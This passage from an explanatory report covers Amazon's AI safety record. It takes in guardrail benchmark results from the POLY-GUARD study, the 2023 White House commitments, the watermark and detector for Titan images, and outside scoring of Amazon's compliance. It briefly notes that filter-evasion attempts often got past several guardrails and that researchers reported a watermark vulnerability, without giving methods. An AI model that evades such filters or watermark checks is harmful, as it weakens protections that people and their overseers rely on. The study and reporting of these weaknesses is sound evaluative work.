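*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested Bedrock and 18 other guardrails on a much harder set of examples. It took over 1,000 rules from more than 150 safety policies of regulators, companies and professional bodies. Language models then wrote examples that broke each rule, and harmless examples on the same subjects. In finance, the rules cover matters such as fraud, insider trading and money laundering.

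The table gives the share of unsafe examples that four of the guardrails caught in four of the areas tested.

| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 53.0% | 33.1% | 79.7% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Safety | 0.0% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| OpenAI OmniMod | 9.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% | 8.9% |
| IBM Granite Guardian (3B) | 86.0% | 74.3% | 90.0% | 79.3% |

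In every area, Bedrock caught more unsafe examples than Microsoft's service and both of OpenAI's, but fewer than IBM's small Granite Guardian model. Its finance scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of the harmless examples, given that Kang and colleagues balanced safe and unsafe ones. That is well above the 2% implied by AWS's figures, but they designed the harmless examples to look suspicious, so ordinary banking questions should cause fewer errors.

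These results don't disprove the 88% claim, because AWS and the researchers measured different things. General content filters look for hate, violence and similar material, which a polite request for help with insider trading doesn't contain. Microsoft's score of zero in finance probably reflects this mismatch more than a broken product. A bank could narrow the gap by adding denied topics for the offences that concern it. For a bank that plans to use only the standard filters, though, 53% is a better guide than 88%. The research team includes people from Virtue AI, an AI security company.

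Kang and colleagues also found that deliberate attempts to evade filters often succeeded against five other leading guardrails. They did not include Bedrock in that test.

### What customers and analysts said

Public comments from customers come mostly through AWS. Chris Waters, chief technology officer of the software company Aha!, said in the April 2024 announcement that Bedrock gave his company "full control over our information" and that Guardrails blocked harmful content. AWS also lists the money transfer company Remitly and the lift maker KONE as users. These endorsements show that businesses want the product, but Waters gave no figures for how much harmful content Guardrails blocked or missed.

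Analysts mostly compared AWS with its competitors. At the preview, Futurum Group's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock Show AWS Gets Generative AI* described Guardrails as more advanced than what Microsoft and Google offered. In a spring 2024 news report by Anirban Ghoshal, an analyst named Park said that IBM had a head start in developing guardrails but that AWS was still early enough to catch up. In July, VentureBeat's *AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock* noted that most services offering a choice of models had similar features. Vasi Philomin of AWS told VentureBeat that customers could now keep all the controls in one place and apply them to any model, even OpenAI's.

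## The White House commitments and the watermark on Titan images

Guardrails leaves most safety decisions to the customer, but the White House commitments were promises about Amazon's own conduct. Amazon made them with Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI on 21 July 2023, four months before AWS announced Guardrails. Adam Selipsky represented Amazon. "These commitments are real and they are concrete," President Biden said before meeting the executives, according to IoT World Today's *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices*.

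### What Amazon promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) sets out eight commitments. Several apply only to models more powerful than any available at the time.

| Subject | What the companies promised | Only for models beyond the frontier? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Use staff and outside experts for red teaming, covering weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias | Yes |
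| Information sharing | Join a forum on safety standards, and work towards sharing risks with other companies and governments | No |
| Model weights (the values a model learns in training) | Limit access to staff who need it, guard against insiders and store the weights securely | Yes |
| Outside reports | Reward people who report weaknesses, or add AI to an existing bug bounty programme | Yes, for new reward schemes |
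| Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated audio and images, and tools to check them | Yes |
| Public reporting | Publish each major model's abilities, limits, suitable uses, societal risks and safety test results | Yes |
| Research on societal risks | Support trust and safety teams, and work on bias, privacy and child protection | No |
| Society's challenges | Support AI research on problems such as cancer and climate change, train students and workers, and help the public understand AI | No |

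The commitment to mark AI content does not cover text, such as a chatbot's written answers, or pictures and sounds that people can easily tell from reality. The mark must identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user.

All eight commitments were voluntary. The White House described them as a first step towards binding rules and attached no penalties. Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of them called for outside oversight without specifying who would do the auditing or hold the companies to account.

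The commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave Titan as an example of a model already at that frontier, along with GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2. These commitments therefore did not cover the Titan models Amazon had already released.

How the commitments apply to later models is less clear. If "current" means July 2023, they cover almost every leading model released since then, but if the frontier moves with each new release, they may never cover a model from a company that doesn't lead the field. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House used a different test that compared each new model with the same company's best existing one.

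Saha has made no known public statement about the commitments, and Amazon's announcement does not mention him. Amazon did cite the AI Service Cards he had launched the year before, Titan's content filters, and CodeWhisperer's security scanning. It called the commitments "aligned with" the way it already worked. That may well be true, but then it is hard to tell what Amazon did because of the commitments and what it would have done anyway. The watermark on Titan images is more useful for judging their effect because it came afterwards.

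### How the watermark works

Swami Sivasubramanian presented Titan Image Generator at re:Invent in November 2023. It creates images from written descriptions, edits existing ones, and puts an invisible watermark on its images by default. ETCentric's *Amazon Previews Titan Image Generator for Bedrock Clients* reports that Vasi Philomin told The Verge this watermarking was among the commitments Amazon had made in July. He also said the mark "cannot be cropped or compressed out". LatestLY reported Sivasubramanian's position that week in almost the same words as Amazon's July statement: AWS would keep promoting "the safe, secure, and transparent development of AI technology".

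Software adds an invisible watermark by changing a picture's pixels in a pattern that a detector can recognise but people can't see. Metadata is a separate record stored in the same file. It can usually hold more information than a watermark, such as the name of the model, but it is lost if someone saves the picture without it. A watermark is meant to stay with the picture when people copy it.

AWS released a watermark detector in April 2024. Customers can upload an image to the Bedrock console, which shows whether the detector found a watermark. Developers can also send images from their own software and get back "GENERATED" or "NOT_GENERATED". A positive result comes with a confidence level, which may be low if someone has altered the image.

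The label "NOT_GENERATED" is easy to misread. In AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator and watermark detection API are now available*, Antje Barth of AWS first tested an image of a green iguana made with Titan, and the detector returned "GENERATED" with high confidence. She then tested an image of a meerkat made with Stable Diffusion, another developer's image model, and got "NOT_GENERATED". The detector had worked correctly, since it looks only for Amazon's watermark, but a newspaper editor who took the label literally would have wrongly believed that the meerkat image was not made with AI.

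Even with a perfect detector of this kind, a negative result is weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 doubtful images, of which 300 are AI-generated and 10 of those come from Titan. The detector flags those 10, but 290 of the remaining 990 are also AI-generated, or about 29%, compared with 30% before the test. A negative result would be much stronger evidence if most AI images came from Amazon, or if one detector could read every company's watermark.

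A positive result is more informative, but it does not show how much of a picture the model made, because Titan can also edit existing photographs. AWS's *Amazon Titan Image Generator G1 model* describes detection as "highly accurate" without giving an error rate, and warns that results may be less accurate for modified images. This is more cautious than what Philomin said in 2023. Researchers at the security company HiddenLayer also reported a vulnerability affecting the watermark in both versions of the generator, so a watermark that resists cropping and compression may not resist all tampering.

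### Who can check an image

When Amazon announced the generator, Gizmodo's *Amazon’s New AI Image Generator Creates an ‘Invisible Watermark’ on Every Deepfake* objected that each business using it would have to work out how its own users could check an image. Gizmodo Australia said that Amazon, like many other companies, was leaving individuals to find out whether a picture was AI-generated. The detector released the following spring helped AWS customers, but most people who see a suspicious picture on social media probably don't have an AWS account.

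According to ETCentric, VentureBeat raised the related problem that Amazon had built its own system while other technology companies were adopting Content Credentials. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) develops Content Credentials, a shared standard for recording where a picture came from.

Amazon later joined the coalition, and in September 2024 it added Content Credentials to Titan's images. Philomin called this "another key step in our journey towards responsible AI" in a statement published by C2PA. The credentials record the model, the platform and the type of task, according to AWS's *Announcing Content Credentials for Amazon Titan Image Generator* (2024), so they can help show whether Titan created a picture or only edited it, which the watermark does not.

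Anyone can drag an image into a public website called Verify to read its credentials. This answers much of Gizmodo's complaint, but not all of it. Verify works only while the image's metadata survives, and a person who wants to mislead others has an obvious reason to remove it. The check designed to withstand copying is in the AWS console.

Gizmodo Australia also complained that Amazon had offered hardly any details about the image generator's abilities, "let alone its training data". Amazon promised to protect customers accused of violating copyright with the generator, which reduces their risk but provides no information about the data. The Transparency Index found similar gaps for Titan's text models. The White House commitments do not address them, because the promise on public reporting does not mention training data.

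AWS has since scheduled the second version of the Titan image generator for retirement on 30 June 2026, according to its *Model lifecycle*. In July, eWeek's *Amazon Scales Back Nova AI Models as Premier Nears End of Life* (2026) relayed a Business Insider report that Amazon was reducing work on the generator's successor, Nova Canvas, and several other models to concentrate on a new frontier model. Nova Canvas reached the end of its life on 30 September, according to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*.

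The detector is still useful after the models are gone, because their images remain in circulation. In August 2026, AWS's documentation listed detection for images from both Titan and Nova Canvas, in two US regions. It described the feature as a preview, although AWS had announced the console version as generally available more than two years earlier.

### Amazon's own progress report

Philomin reported on Amazon's work in July 2024, shortly before the first anniversary of the commitments. Amazon's *A progress update on our commitment to safe, responsible generative AI* (2024) doesn't mention the White House, but its headings closely follow several of the commitments.

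On testing, Philomin said that Titan Text had been through several rounds of red teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but he gave no results. For public reporting, he pointed to more than ten AI Service Cards. On information sharing, he said Amazon had joined the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a government-led group, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Amazon was also giving the institute $5 million in computing credits and working with Thorn, a child protection organisation, to make its generative AI harder to misuse.

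Saha's examples of AI helping society were mostly customers' projects. Brainbox AI had built an assistant on AWS to help buildings use less energy, and the drug maker Gilead was using AWS to plan clinical studies. Amazon also had a programme to give two million people free AI training by 2025.

Philomin's report does not discuss two of the eight commitments, securing model weights and rewarding people who report weaknesses. Amazon may have been doing both. A company may have good reason not to publish details of its security, but Amazon could at least have said whether it had a programme against insider threats.

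In a separate article marking the anniversary, Amazon said it had made "significant progress" and described public concerns about AI as "understandable yet still largely abstract". In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, who assesses AI companies' safety work, said that most signatories were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Grant Fergusson of the digital policy group EPIC complained that companies said they had done red teaming without revealing what they tested for or what they found. Neither man singled out Amazon, but Fergusson's complaint applies to Philomin's report.

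### An independent score

The most detailed outside assessment is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They adapted the method of the Transparency Index, on which two of them also work, to score 16 companies, including those that signed later, on 30 questions drawn from the eight commitments. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had taken the relevant action. The two scorers agreed on about 76% of the answers and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

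Amazon earned 20 of the 30 points, or 66.7%, above the average of 53.3%. It tied with Meta for fifth place, behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13.3%.

| Commitment | Amazon's points | Average of all companies | What the researchers did not find at Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 1 of 3 (33%) | 35% | Outside red teaming; tests of self-replication, tool use and interaction between systems |
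| Information sharing | 3 of 4 (75%) | 53% | Private sharing with the government |
| Model weights | 1 of 3 (33%) | 23% | An insider threat programme covering Nova; limits on staff access |
| Outside reports | 1 of 2 (50%) | 34% | A new bounty, contest or prize |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 (100%) | 92% | Nothing missing |
| Public reporting | 6 of 7 (86%) | 64% | Results of adversarial testing |
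| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 (75%) | 55% | Evidence of an empowered trust and safety team |
| Society's challenges | 1 of 3 (33%) | 35% | Non-commercial support for research; help for the public in understanding AI |

Five of the ten points Amazon missed were each earned by at most three companies, and no company earned the point for helping the public understand AI. On these five points, Amazon did no worse than most of the industry.

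Two of the other lost points are debatable. The White House text lets a company either create a reward scheme or add AI to an existing bug bounty programme. Amazon had done the second, but Wang and colleagues gave a separate point for each, so Amazon lost one. They also said they found no evidence of outside red teaming, yet their explanation for another lost point noted that Amazon reported using it. With both points, Amazon would have 22, the same as Microsoft's actual score, though a more generous reading might also raise other companies' scores.

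Amazon had to do little to earn some of its points. It received two for information sharing because it belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, although there was no public evidence of what it had shared there. Its full marks for marking AI content include an automatic point for audio, because the Nova models of the time didn't produce any. Amazon has since released Nova Sonic, which generates speech, so a new assessment would need to evaluate audio, though the White House text exempts the default voices of AI assistants.

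Amazon's scores for images have more evidence behind them. It had a watermark, a detector and a seat on C2PA's steering committee, and it said it was also marking every image and video that Nova generated. This commitment was one of the easier ones to verify because outsiders can test an image, whereas they can't easily check who has access to Amazon's model weights. The scores therefore measure what Amazon documented, and the company may have done more than it published. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define success and require companies to report what they have done.

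### The safety framework and the commitments now

In May 2024 Amazon and 15 other companies signed a further set of voluntary promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul. Amazon published a frontier model safety framework in 2025, too late to count in Wang and colleagues' scoring. Amazon says there that it will test its most capable models against "Critical Capability Thresholds", levels of ability that could create severe risks to the public. It plans to combine automated tests with red teaming by its own experts and outside firms, since one test can rarely show whether a model has reached a threshold.

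The framework is more specific than the White House commitments, which include testing but don't define which results would be cause for concern. But it is Amazon's own policy, and Amazon's staff decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

The Biden administration arranged the White House commitments, and they were still in place in August 2025, according to Wang and colleagues, although President Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI that January. Under the text of the commitments, the companies intend to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues come into force. The text does not specify whether foreign laws such as the EU's AI Act would count, and it does not assign anyone to check compliance.

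Amazon is still releasing models to which the promises could apply. In December 2026 it unveiled Ergo, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights (Moore, 2026, *AWS unveils Ergo, its US-made, open-weight AI model*). Releasing the weights doesn't break the promise to protect model weights, which covers only proprietary, unreleased ones.
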